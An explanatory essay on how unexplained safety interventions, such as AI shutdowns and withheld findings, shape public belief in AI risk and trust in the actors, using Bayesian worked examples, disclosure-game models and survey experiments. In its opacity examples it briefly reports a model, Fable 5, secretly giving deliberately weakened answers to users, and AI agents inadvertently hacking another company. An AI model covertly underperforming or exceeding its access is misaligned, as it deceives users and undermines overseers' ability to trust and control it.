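# How unexplained safety interventions shape public belief in AI risk claims

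## What counts as an unexplained safety intervention

An unexplained safety intervention stops, limits or withdraws something on safety grounds without the public learning the reason, the evidence or even that it happened. For example, a government might order a company to switch off an artificial intelligence (AI) system and decline to say what is wrong with it. A company might also build a model, judge it too dangerous to sell, and publish nothing that would let outsiders check that judgment.

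People who hear of such an action can interpret it in at least two ways. Some make a danger inference, concluding that the hazard must be real because nobody gives up a valuable product without good reason. Others make a motive inference, concluding from the lack of explanation that the actor wanted publicity, an edge over a rival or a political win. The question is which interpretation is more common, among whom, and how it affects belief in AI risk.

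AI risk claims are statements that AI systems could cause serious harm. Some concern misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by breaking into a computer network. Others concern loss of human control, in which AI systems act in ways that nobody intended and that people cannot stop, leading in the extreme case to human extinction. The same news story can raise both concerns. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered a letter whose signatories predicted more frequent and more complicated AI cyberattacks. The article also reported that OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July, and that this and other breaches had raised fears of AI agents "running amok". Someone who hears that a government has shut down a model "for safety" may become more afraid of misuse or more afraid of losing control of AI, and a poll question about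 one fear can miss a change in the other.

The OpenAI board's firing of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 is a borderline case. The board removed a person and did not cite safety, but many onlookers assumed safety was the reason.

### Four degrees of opacity

Actors can hold back more or less. From the most open to the most hidden:

- **A reason without the evidence.** In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had restricted access to the findings, but they named no algorithm and withheld their methods.
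- **Only a label.** In June 2026 the US government cited national security when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, in a letter that gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- **No reason.** An invented case: a company takes a model off its menu and posts a notice that the model is no longer available.
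- **A hidden action.** Anthropic's Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling the user, as Fortune (2026) reported.

When the actor gives no reason for an intervention, the public has to guess whether safety was a factor. Such cases are usually documented only after someone reveals the reason, so the known ones are probably a skewed sample.

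The legal scholar David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) offers a finer way to rank these cases, using the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is shallow when people know that somebody is withholding something from them, and deep when they don't know there is anything to ask about. Pozen places secrets on a continuum between the two, based on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out.

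By those measures, the cryptography announcement involved a shallow secret. Anyone could read that the weaknesses existed and that they did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The Fable 5 restriction is harder to classify. Anthropic had described it in the system card, the technical document that a developer publishes alongside a model, so readers of that document knew of the general practice, but users could not tell when an answer had been weakened. (Anthropic soon changed course and promised to notify users, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.) How deep a secret is depends on how broadly one describes it, which Pozen calls the problem of specification.

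The depth of a secret matters because a fully hidden action cannot change anyone's mind until it comes out, and people then judge the concealment along with the action. Pozen reports Scheppele's view that someone who hides even the existence of a secret may be embarrassed by it or may care little for those who don't know, so deep secrets more often accompany bad faith. There are innocent exceptions, such as surprise parties. Still, people would probably infer more about the motives behind a hidden restriction, once they discovered it, than about those behind an openly announced one.

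### Reasons for silence, good and bad

The most important legitimate reason for leaving an intervention unexplained is that the explanation could be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if published. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, distinguished several forms in *Information Hazards* (2011). In a data hazard, specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous even without the details. In an attention hazard, the facts are already public, and drawing attention to them causes the harm.

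These forms put different limits on what an actor can say. If only the data are dangerous, the actor can describe the hazard freely and withhold the data. If the idea itself is dangerous, even a one-sentence explanation reveals some of it. In Bostrom's example, demonstrating that a nuclear bomb can be built makes others more likely to try to build one and succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted some of this risk in December by announcing that weaknesses exist, since attackers could infer that searching for them would be worthwhile.

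But secrecy can backfire. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. This is another example of the danger inference, made by the people the secrecy was meant to thwart. He adds that censoring a book may lead more people to read it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considers rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

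The law can also require or permit silence. The American state secrets doctrine allows the executive branch to withhold information in a lawsuit on national security grounds. *The Shadow of State Secrets* (2020) describes how the doctrine became prominent after 2001, when the executive used it against suits alleging constitutional and human rights violations and sometimes asked courts to dismiss them outright.

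An intervention may also go unexplained because it is urgent or because the investigation is unfinished. A health agency that pauses a vaccine after a handful of illnesses usually does not yet know whether the vaccine caused them, so it cannot fully explain the pause. Both reasons weaken with time. Urgency is a much poorer excuse for saying little after a month than on the first day.

Weak evidence is the most obvious illegitimate reason for withholding an explanation, because an actor who could not defend the decision in public has a motive not to try. Another is self-interest, such as wanting to hamper a competitor, make a product look powerful or hide a mistake. Governments may also want to hide illegal or possibly illegal conduct. Writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, the law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon examined secrets of this kind that the public knows exist.

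When an actor withholds its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it has a good reason. An official with thin evidence can always say that publication would help attackers, and nobody can test that claim without seeing the evidence. Pozen's point about what sorts of people know suggests a partial remedy, which is to show the evidence to someone with different interests. In the cryptography case, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. The NSA's call gives the companies' claims some support, but the companies had also consulted the government on what to disclose and when, so the agency is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

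### Three things that can change

"Public reaction" covers three separate outcomes. Hazard belief is how likely or serious a person thinks the danger is. Trust in the actor is how much the person believes that the organization that intervened is competent and honest about its motives. Support for safety rules is whether the person wants laws or standards that restrict AI.

*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019) defines trust as perceived competence, benevolence (whether the agency cares about the public's welfare) and integrity (whether it is truthful and keeps its promises). In the paper's Dutch survey, answers to all nine trust questions were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into a single scale. People seem to judge an agency as a whole, so suspicion about its motives may well make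 them doubt its competence too.

An invented example shows how the three outcomes can move in different directions. A city uses an AI system to dispatch ambulances. One morning the mayor suspends it "for safety" and refuses to say more. Pollsters surveyed residents the week before, and they repeat the survey the week after. The share who think the system is dangerous has risen from 40 to 55 percent, because many residents assume the mayor must have seen something alarming. The share who trust the mayor has fallen from 60 to 45 percent, because many also suspect a cover-up. Support for a law that would let the mayor suspend any AI system in the city has fallen from 50 to 42 percent.

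It is consistent for the same resident to fear the machine more, trust the mayor less, and object to giving the mayor more power over machines. But an AI safety campaigner would call the mayor's silence a success if they saw only the figure for fear, and a disaster if they saw only the figure for support for the mayor's powers.

The wording of the rule also matters. Support might have gone up if the pollsters had asked about a law requiring the mayor to publish reasons for every suspension. Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026, when it objected to the government's order but supported a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute.

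### Four effects to test

If people infer danger from an unexplained intervention, belief in the hazard should rise among those who learn of it but not among similar people who do not. If people known to have heard of it do not change their minds, that counts against the effect. An overall rise in the polls after a shutdown is weak evidence either way, because a week of AI news can make a danger feel closer whatever the news is about.

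Backlash is a fall in support for the actor, the measure or the safety case caused by the intervention. Researchers can attribute it to the missing explanation only if support falls further than it would have after the same action with reasons given. If an explained shutdown loses just as much support, people are angry about losing the product, and the missing reasons did no extra damage. Researchers can also ask people why they think the actor intervened. Answers about publicity or politics, unlike answers about inconvenience, suggest that people are inferring a motive.

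The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to later warnings because earlier ones seemed to be false alarms, so it cannot be detected from a single episode. Testing for it requires comparing people who lived through an earlier warning that came to nothing with people who did not. The effect is present if the first group responds less to the next warning, and absent if it responds equally or more strongly. A precaution that works also removes the evidence that it was needed (the prevention paradox). When a shutdown is unexplained and nothing bad follows, the public cannot tell whether it prevented a disaster or was a mistake.

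Polarization is a widening gap in belief between groups, here mostly political parties, and averages can hide it. Suppose two parties are the same size, and half of each party's supporters think AI is dangerous. After a shutdown, that share rises to 60 percent in one party and falls to 40 percent in the other. The national average is still 50 percent, even though the parties are now 20 points apart. If both parties move by the same amount in the same direction, belief has shifted without polarizing.

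These effects can occur together. An intervention could convince one party's voters of the danger, make the other party's voters trust the actor less, and leave everyone slower to react the next time.

### The same action, with and without reasons

To measure the effect of giving no explanation, researchers have to compare an unexplained intervention with a case where the same actor takes the same action against the same hazard and gives reasons. Comparing it with no intervention mixes the effect of the missing explanation with the effect of the intervention itself.

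In the ambulance case, belief in the hazard rose by 15 points, to 55 percent, but the polls before and after can't show whether the mayor's silence raised or lowered belief compared with publishing a report. If the report had described a grave fault, belief might have reached 70 percent, so silence would have kept it lower. If the report had described a small fault, belief might have stopped at 45 percent, so silence would have left people more frightened than the facts warranted.

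Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues built this comparison into an experiment with 1,546 Dutch adults, each assigned to read about a regulator for financial markets, health care or education. A control group read only a general description of the agency. The others read that the agency had caught an offender, given it a second chance and later penalized it. Some of them read only about the decisions, while others also read about the procedure, the reasons, or both. Reading about the decisions in any form raised trust in the education and health regulators but had no significant effect on trust in the financial regulator. Giving the reasons raised trust more than the other forms of disclosure only for the education regulator.

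Even the people who got the bare decision had already read what the offender did and whom it harmed, so they could work out the reason for the penalty. A member of the public who hears only the words "national security" has no comparable information. The design therefore does not support the conclusion that reasons hardly matter, and the experiment probably understates the harm of giving no explanation at all. Fining a school is also very different from switching off an AI model.

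Asking for reasons is also asking for less than full openness. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that decision-makers who met behind closed doors could make their decisions considerably more acceptable by justifying them carefully afterwards. Opening the whole process to the public worked better than careful justification only when it showed respectful and rational argument. An actor holding hazardous information may therefore be more able than it thinks to explain a decision acceptably without disclosing everything.

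It is almost never possible to compare a real intervention with and without an explanation, because each happens only once. Actors also do not choose silence at random. They may keep quiet because the hazard is unusually grave or because the case for acting is unusually weak, and either could affect the public directly. Other people also start offering their own explanations within hours.

By Caputo and colleagues' account, the cryptography episode had all of these problems in six days. On Monday Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On Wednesday the NSA urged organizations to speed up upgrades immediately, and eight large technology companies backed the call. The same day the NSA and two other government offices denied any "immediate and widespread threat".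 Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and Bitcoin plunged. The companies' joint statement, which concerned different weaknesses from Monday's, came only on Saturday. If a poll on Sunday had found the public more worried, it could not have shown whether the secrecy, the warnings, the reassurances or the market caused the increase.

Outside the laboratory, the closest thing to a fair comparison is a natural experiment, in which a real event affects some people or periods but not others that are otherwise similar. The vaccine suspensions of 2021 come closer to this than anything in AI, because several European governments paused the same vaccine within days of one another while others kept using it.

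## What a rational observer should infer from action without reasons

A resident in the ambulance example who came to fear the system more and trust the mayor less could have reasoned correctly to both views from the same event. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from new evidence, shows how. The observer compares how likely the evidence would be if the hazard were real with how likely it would be if there were no hazard. If the evidence is three times as likely with a real hazard, the odds that the hazard is real triple.

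An unexplained intervention is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on who acted. The observer is usually unsure about both the actor and the risk, and so has to update beliefs about both at once.

### A worked example

Suppose an actor (a government or a company) shuts down an AI system for safety. Beforehand, an observer puts the chance that the system is dangerous at 0.2. The observer also thinks the actor could be either careful or self-interested.

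A careful actor intervenes with probability 0.8 if the hazard is real and 0.1 if it is not. A self-interested actor wants publicity or an advantage over a rival, so it intervenes with probability 0.5 either way. Careful actors sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet, such as an information hazard, and they give no explanation after 30 percent of their interventions. Self-interested actors give none after 90 percent. The observer trusts the actor enough to give it a 0.6 chance of being careful. These figures are invented, so only the pattern could carry over to real cases.

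Multiplying the chance of intervening by the chance of explaining or staying silent gives the probability of each event:

| | Hazard is real | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Careful actor intervenes and explains | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |
| Careful actor intervenes silently | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| Self-interested actor intervenes and explains | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
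| Self-interested actor intervenes silently | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

The observer then weights each probability by how plausible that combination of actor and hazard seemed beforehand:

| Combination | Beforehand | Explained action | Silent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, hazard real | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.12 × 0.56 = 0.0672 | 0.12 × 0.24 = 0.0288 |
| Careful, no hazard | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.48 × 0.07 = 0.0336 | 0.48 × 0.03 = 0.0144 |
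| Self-interested, hazard real | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.0040 | 0.08 × 0.45 = 0.0360 |
| Self-interested, no hazard | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.0160 | 0.32 × 0.45 = 0.1440 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.1208 | 0.2232 |

Hazard belief is the sum of the two rows in which the hazard is real, divided by the column total. Trust is the sum of the two rows in which the actor is careful, divided by the same total.

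- After an explained action, hazard belief is (0.0672 + 0.0040) ÷ 0.1208 = 0.59, and trust is (0.0672 + 0.0336) ÷ 0.1208 = 0.83.
- After a silent action, hazard belief is (0.0288 + 0.0360) ÷ 0.2232 = 0.29, and trust is (0.0288 + 0.0144) ÷ 0.2232 = 0.19.

The unexplained shutdown makes a rational observer think the system is somewhat more dangerous and trust the motives of whoever shut it down much less. Both inferences are correct here, and they come from the same calculation.

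### What the silence adds to the action

The rise in hazard belief from 0.20 to 0.29 is due to the intervention, and the actor's silence makes it smaller. To separate the two effects, suppose the observer first learns only that the actor has intervened, and later learns whether it will give reasons. The intervention alone raises hazard belief to (0.12 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.344 = 0.40, where 0.344 is the overall chance of an intervention. Learning that no explanation is coming then lowers hazard belief to 0.29, which removes more than half of the increase.

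Trust falls from 0.60 to 0.42 on news of the intervention, and then to 0.19. The first drop follows from the assumption that careful actors intervene less often overall (24 percent of the time) than self-interested ones (50 percent). That assumption may not hold everywhere, and an intervention by a regulator known for its reluctance to act might not reduce trust at all.

The lost trust matters when the same actor warns about something else. If a new hazard also has a prior of 0.2, an observer who has seen one silent shutdown starts with a trust of 0.19. A fully explained intervention then raises hazard belief only to 0.41, instead of the 0.59 it would have reached before the shutdown. A second silent intervention raises it only to 0.22. The observer discounts the new warning, as in the cry-wolf effect, although no alarm has proved false and the observer has learned nothing more about the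 original system.

Explaining an action also builds trust, which makes later unexplained actions more convincing. If the earlier action came with reasons, trust is 0.83, and a later silent intervention on a new hazard raises belief to 0.41. An actor that expects to need secrecy one day therefore has good reason to explain everything it can before then.

### How observers drift apart

A wary observer also thinks the hazard has a 0.2 chance of being real, but gives the actor only a 0.2 chance of being careful. For this observer, the probability of a silent action is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.408 if the hazard is real and 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.366 if it is not. The ratio of the two is 1.11, so the observer's belief in the hazard rises only from 0.2 to 0.22.

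| | Hazard belief | Trust in the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting observer, beforehand | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Trusting observer, after a silent action | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Trusting observer, after an explained action | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Wary observer, beforehand | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wary observer, after a silent action | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Wary observer, after an explained action | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The two observers agreed about the hazard beforehand, but a silent shutdown leaves them 7 points apart. It brings them closer together on trust, but only because both now have so little of it. An explained shutdown leaves them 18 points apart on the hazard. The gap is wider because an explanation in this model works only as a sign of good character, and the wary observer needs more convincing of that.

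Evidence that both observers can check for themselves narrows the gap between them because it doesn't depend on the actor's word. Suppose the explanation includes a new test result that is ten times as likely if the hazard is real as if it isn't. Each observer's odds grow tenfold, and belief in the hazard rises to 0.93 for the trusting observer and 0.88 for the wary one. The gap shrinks to 6 points.

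People on both sides may sincerely want such evidence published. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, when two people start from different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to move the other, on average, toward their own starting view. A campaigner who fears an AI system and an executive who thinks it harmless can therefore both call for disclosure, each expecting to be vindicated.

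So far everyone's hazard belief has risen. It falls below the prior only if the silent action is more likely without a hazard than with one. This could happen if self-interested companies hide real faults to avoid investigation and stage dramatic withdrawals of harmless products. If we change one assumption, so that the self-interested actor intervenes with probability 0.3 when the hazard is real and 0.6 when it is not, the same silent action moves two reasonable observers in opposite directions. The trusting observer's hazard belief rises slightly to 0.21, while the wary observer's falls to 0.13.

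*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when two rational people can shift their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. If they agree on how the evidence depends on the hypothesis, and differ only in how likely they thought the hypothesis was beforehand, their beliefs must shift in the same direction. For the shifts to be opposite, something other than the hypothesis must also influence the evidence, and they must disagree about it. In the paper's example, two spectators glimpse a chess game and see that white is winning, but each believes a different player has the white pieces, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is stronger. Similarly, observers of an unexplained shutdown can draw opposite conclusions about the risk if they disagree about whether to trust the actor.

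Jern and colleagues also discuss a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous that comes close to the subject of safety interventions. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real technical breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was not. Both groups may have reasoned properly if supporters expected breakdowns in a safe plant and opponents did not. Jern and colleagues offer this as an explanation that the data cannot rule out, and nobody knows whether the participants thought that way. When Jern and colleagues drew probabilities at random for models of this kind, beliefs diverged in only about 5 to 12 percent of trials, so divergence requires fairly particular assumptions.

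In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that standard Bayesians cannot predict the direction in which their own opinions will move. This further limits how much polarization this kind of reasoning can explain. A Bayesian's belief today must equal the probability-weighted average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow. In the worked example, the trusting observer expects an explained action 12 percent of the time, an unexplained one 22 percent and no action 66 percent. If nothing happens, belief in the hazard falls to about 0.10, and the weighted average across the three outcomes is exactly 0.2, the starting belief. If Democrats and Republicans could each predict how the next shutdown would shift their own views, whatever its details, this model could not explain it.

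### Counting alarms that come to nothing

In the two-actor model, trust is a judgment about motives. People also judge an actor by its record, and a Beta distribution is the usual way to represent that judgment. It describes uncertainty about a proportion, here the share of an actor's alarms that are real, using two numbers that work like counts of real and false alarms. The estimated share is the count of real alarms divided by the total.

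An observer who starts with a Beta(3, 2) prior estimates that 3/5 of alarms, or 60 percent, are real. Each confirmed alarm adds one to the first number, and each false alarm adds one to the second. After three false alarms in a row, the distribution is Beta(3, 5) and the estimate falls to 3/8, or about 38 percent. If the fourth alarm is real, the estimate rises only to 4/9, or about 44 percent.

Length of record matters as much as its average. An observer at Beta(30, 20) also starts from 60 percent, but three false alarms bring the estimate down only to 30 ÷ 53 = 57 percent. A weather service with decades of warnings behind it might be in this position. AI companies and newly founded safety agencies are not, and a few alarms that seem to come to nothing could damage them badly. (How much false alarms damage real warning systems is an empirical question, and the answer is less tidy than the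 arithmetic.)

The tally also assumes that the observer learns whether each alarm was real. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. Participants imagined living on an alien planet where news stations with panels of five experts endorsed a blue or a green policy. One station was usually right, one was random, one was usually wrong, and one leaned toward blue. When the planet lit up in the correct color after every choice, participants learned how informative each station was, roughly as the Bayesian model predicts. The ideal learner in this setting keeps the same kind of tally described above. When the feedback was noisy, participants still learned but struggled to detect the slanted station, which is the closest match for a company or government with a motive to exaggerate.

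Safety interventions offer even worse feedback because of the prevention paradox: a successful precaution makes a real alarm look false. Suppose an actor raises ten alarms, six of them real, and its precautions avert the harm in five of the six. The public sees one disaster and nine quiet outcomes. An observer who starts with a Beta(3, 2) prior and counts every quiet outcome as a false alarm ends at Beta(4, 11), believing that 27 percent of the actor's alarms are real. An observer who knew which alarms were real would end at Beta(9, 6), or 60 percent.

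The mistake is to treat "nothing happened" as "nothing would have happened." A quiet outcome is certain after a false alarm, but if the precaution works five times in six, it is also likely after a real one. Under Bayes' rule, one quiet outcome should therefore lower the estimate only from 60 to about 59 percent, whereas counting it as a miss lowers it to 50. If the precaution always works, a quiet outcome should not change the estimate. Never releasing a dangerous model comes close to this case, because the model can then harm the public only if someone steals it or it escapes.

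To make the right adjustment, however, an observer has to know what harm the actor feared and how well the precaution guards against it. Someone who hears only that a system is off "for safety" knows neither. An explanation given at the time would let people work out later whether a year without incident was evidence about the risk.

*Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in public health. Where COVID-19 measures succeeded, few people knew anyone who was seriously ill, and some took this as proof of overreaction. In a divided society, the paper adds, one group may credit the measures for the absence of illness while another concludes that they were pointless. The paper presents these as general principles and does not test them, but the mechanism fits the two-actor model well. When nothing bad happens, the outcome is ambiguous, so people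 interpret it according to the trust they already have.

Voters may punish elected officials for a precaution before its outcome is known. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models elections in which politicians have private information about their own motives. In the model, fully rational voters who know that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters still punish one who spends more. However, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a survey study checked against election results, found strong support for prevention policies and for candidates who pursue them, even in the most opposed groups. People may therefore welcome precautions in general and object only when they cannot tell why someone took a particular one.

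### When silence is bad news

The rates of silence in the worked example, 30 and 90 percent, were assumptions. Economists who have asked why an actor with good evidence would ever stay silent start from the idea that it would disclose the evidence.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie. If he says "at least six," buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because he would have said seven if there were seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects this, so he tells them the true number.

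Economists call this result unraveling, because those with the strongest evidence publish first and the rest follow in turn. Suppose a government's evidence for a shutdown has a strength from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the government wants the public to think it as strong as possible. If every government kept quiet, the public would assume an average strength of 3, so governments with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. The average among those still silent would then be 2, so a government with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and a government with a 2 would publish. Only governments with a 1 would stay silent, so the public could infer from silence that the evidence was as weak as possible.

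Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman and a buyer, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism." He admitted that the assumptions were extreme. In his model, the buyer can verify the facts the salesman reports and detect that he is holding something back.

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops early if disclosure is costly. In his model, as summarized in *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu 2015), a manager publishes only information above some threshold of quality, because publishing has a cost. In the government example, suppose publication takes away 1.2 points of strength, perhaps because the report would help attackers. Governments with a 4 or a 5 still publish. A government with a 3 would be left with 1.8 if it published, so it does better by staying silent and being judged at the silent group's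 average of 2. Silence is still bad news, but some silent governments now have respectable cases.

Unraveling also fails if the audience can't tell whether the actor has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers hold back even forecasts whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings: a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same theme in several later models, where unraveling fails because nobody can prove that they have no evidence.

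A legal ban on publication has a similar effect. Suppose half of all governments cannot publish, whatever their evidence, and the public does not know which. The silent governments include the banned ones, whose evidence has an average strength of 3, and the free ones whose evidence has a strength of 1 or 2. The average across all silent governments is about 2.6, not far below the 3 that the public would assume if it knew nothing. If the public knew that the ban covered every government, silence would be uninformative.

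The two-actor model has the same extremes. If careful actors always explained themselves, a silent action could only come from a self-interested one. Trust would fall to zero, and hazard belief would stay at 0.2 because the self-interested actor's decisions don't depend on the hazard. If the law silenced everyone, the public would learn only that someone had acted, and hazard belief would be 0.40 and trust 0.42. A careful actor that cannot publish therefore gains a lot if it can prove that someone else is preventing it from doing so.

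This reasoning assumes that the audience knows what the actor wants it to believe, as buyers know that the seller wants the box to look full. A government defending a shutdown wants the danger to look serious, so its silence should count as evidence against the danger. If a manufacturer withdraws a product without comment, its silence should count as evidence of danger, because it wants the product to look harmless. An AI company that withholds a model may want the model to look powerful to investors and safe to regulators. The public then doesn't know which claim to doubt, so skepticism is of little use.

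Grossman considered warranties as a substitute for disclosures that nobody can verify. A car seller may be unable to prove that the car is well built, but he can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which anyone can observe. An actor with secret evidence could make a similar promise, such as compensation if an independent inspector later finds no fault. The promise could not depend on whether the harm occurs, since a successful precaution prevents it.

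### Where real people depart from the model

Real observers don't calculate four probabilities, and many will not notice that an explanation is missing. In laboratory versions of the disclosure game, receivers are often less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. Schulz and colleagues found that participants began by assuming that sources were helpful. Such an audience would react to an unexplained shutdown with more fear and less distrust than the worked example suggests, at least until someone pointed out the silence.

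In the model, beliefs about the hazard and beliefs about the actor also start out independent. In politics they are often correlated. Someone who thinks AI risk is exaggerated may distrust an AI safety agency for that reason, and both beliefs then weaken their response to its warnings.

People may also count the same evidence twice. In *Distrust in experts and the origins of disagreement*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) propose that people follow Bayes' rule except that they first use evidence to update their trust in an expert, then use that updated trust to interpret the same evidence. In the shutdown example, an observer might let the silence lower trust to 0.19 and then use that lower trust to interpret the same silent shutdown again. Hazard belief would end at 0.22 instead of the correct 0.29. After an explained action, the same error would raise hazard belief to 0.64 instead of the correct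 0.59. Double counting therefore makes explained actions more persuasive and unexplained ones less persuasive. In a working-paper version by Hsiaw and Cheng, the same bias makes first impressions of credibility last and makes too little trust hard to repair, so an actor whose first public intervention goes unexplained may still be distrusted long after it has begun to give reasons.

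## Experiments on withheld reasons

In the two-actor model, news of an intervention raises belief in the hazard, but the lack of an explanation reverses part of that rise and removes most of the trust. Researchers can test whether real people react this way by showing everyone the same document or action and randomly varying what else they learn. Most such experiments are about a plane crash, arms sales, phone masts or vaccines. The few about AI concern chatbots, and none involves shutting anything down.

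### Black boxes on a crash report

*Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) tested how people respond when they can see that a government is withholding information. It used the case of TWA Flight 800, a passenger jet that exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion, but a long-lived conspiracy theory holds that the US Navy accidentally hit the plane with a missile and the government covered it up.

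In the first experiment, 2,524 users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a short article that gave both versions. One group then read three government documents supporting the official account. Another group read the same documents with black boxes printed over blank space, so that text seemed to be missing though none was. A control group read old recipes. Everyone then rated five statements about the crash. The researchers averaged each person's ratings into a score from 1 to 6, where higher scores meant more belief in the conspiracy, and counted anyone above the midpoint as an adherent.

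The second experiment had 2,515 new participants. Before reading, people in the black-box group saw a note saying that details had been redacted because they would threaten aviation safety and national security.

| Average score (share of adherents) | Recipes | Full documents | Documents with black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no reason for the boxes | 2.60 (26%) | 2.32 (18%) | 2.52 (24%) |
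| Second experiment, security reason | 2.64 (29%) | 2.35 (20%) | 2.50 (24%) |

The redaction boxes raised conspiracy belief in both experiments. In the first, belief rose by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and the redacted documents were not detectably more persuasive than the recipes. In the second, the redacted documents were about half as persuasive as the unredacted ones.

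The results don't show that the security note caused that improvement. The boxes added 0.19 points without a reason and 0.14 with one, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so chance could easily produce the gap. The two experiments also ran more than a year apart, and participants weren't randomly assigned to get the note. A "national security" label clearly failed to remove the suspicion, and it is unknown whether the label reduced it at all.

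Nyhan and colleagues expected the redaction boxes to affect mainly people who already leaned toward conspiracy theories, but they found no such pattern in either experiment. In the first, the effect was clear among people without that leaning. An agency that publishes a heavily redacted report on an AI system should therefore not assume that the redactions will affect only habitual conspiracy theorists.

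People who read the redacted documents were no more suspicious than people who read the recipes in either experiment, which is mildly encouraging if the agency is deciding whether to publish the redacted report. But the recipe readers didn't know that the government was withholding documents, so the experiments don't show how publishing a redacted report compares with openly refusing to publish one.

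Believers in the Flight 800 theory think the government caused the deaths, whereas an official who seems to be hiding something after an AI shutdown could be hiding either a weak case for the shutdown or a danger worse than anyone has admitted. The first suspicion lowers belief in the hazard and the second raises it, so the result applies better to trust in the official than to fear of AI.

### When secrecy impresses people

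Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found an effect that looks like the reverse. They describe a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that secret information must be good information.

Van Boven and Judd described two of the experiments in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times. In one, participants read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers randomly labeled one paper as formerly classified and the other as always public. Most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned. In the other experiment, people read a 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret found it more useful and accurate, and judged the officials who relied on it to be wiser.

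Secrecy had a modest effect on quality ratings in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013), where secret information averaged 7.46 and public information 6.93 on a scale from 1 to 11. Dick Heuer, commenting under Richey's post, objected that preferring classified information is a bias only if that information is not more reliable. That seems right, since someone who knows nothing else about a memo could reasonably take its classification as a small sign of quality.

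One likely reason secrecy helped in these experiments but hurt in the crash experiments is that Travers and colleagues let everyone read the whole document. It kept the prestige of having been secret, but nothing in it was still hidden. The blacked-out passages in the crash documents suggested that something was still missing. Readers of those documents had also just learned that some people suspected a cover-up, which suggested a motive for hiding things, whereas nobody had accused the officials in the arms-sale memos of anything. The experiments also asked different questions. A person can believe both that secret intelligence is usually good and that a particular government is keeping it secret for bad reasons.

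In terms of the two-actor model, people can use a "secret" label to judge how good the actor's information is, and a visible gap to judge the actor's motives. An official who says an AI shutdown rests on classified intelligence sends both signals. Which signal dominates probably depends on whether anyone has already suggested a bad motive.

People did not have to take the information on faith in any of the arms-sale experiments. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) comes closer. It uses two survey experiments on nationally representative samples to argue that statements from unnamed officials can raise support for military action, because people infer from them that the policy is succeeding. Anonymous briefings after a shutdown might similarly make the action look sounder without adding evidence that outsiders could check.

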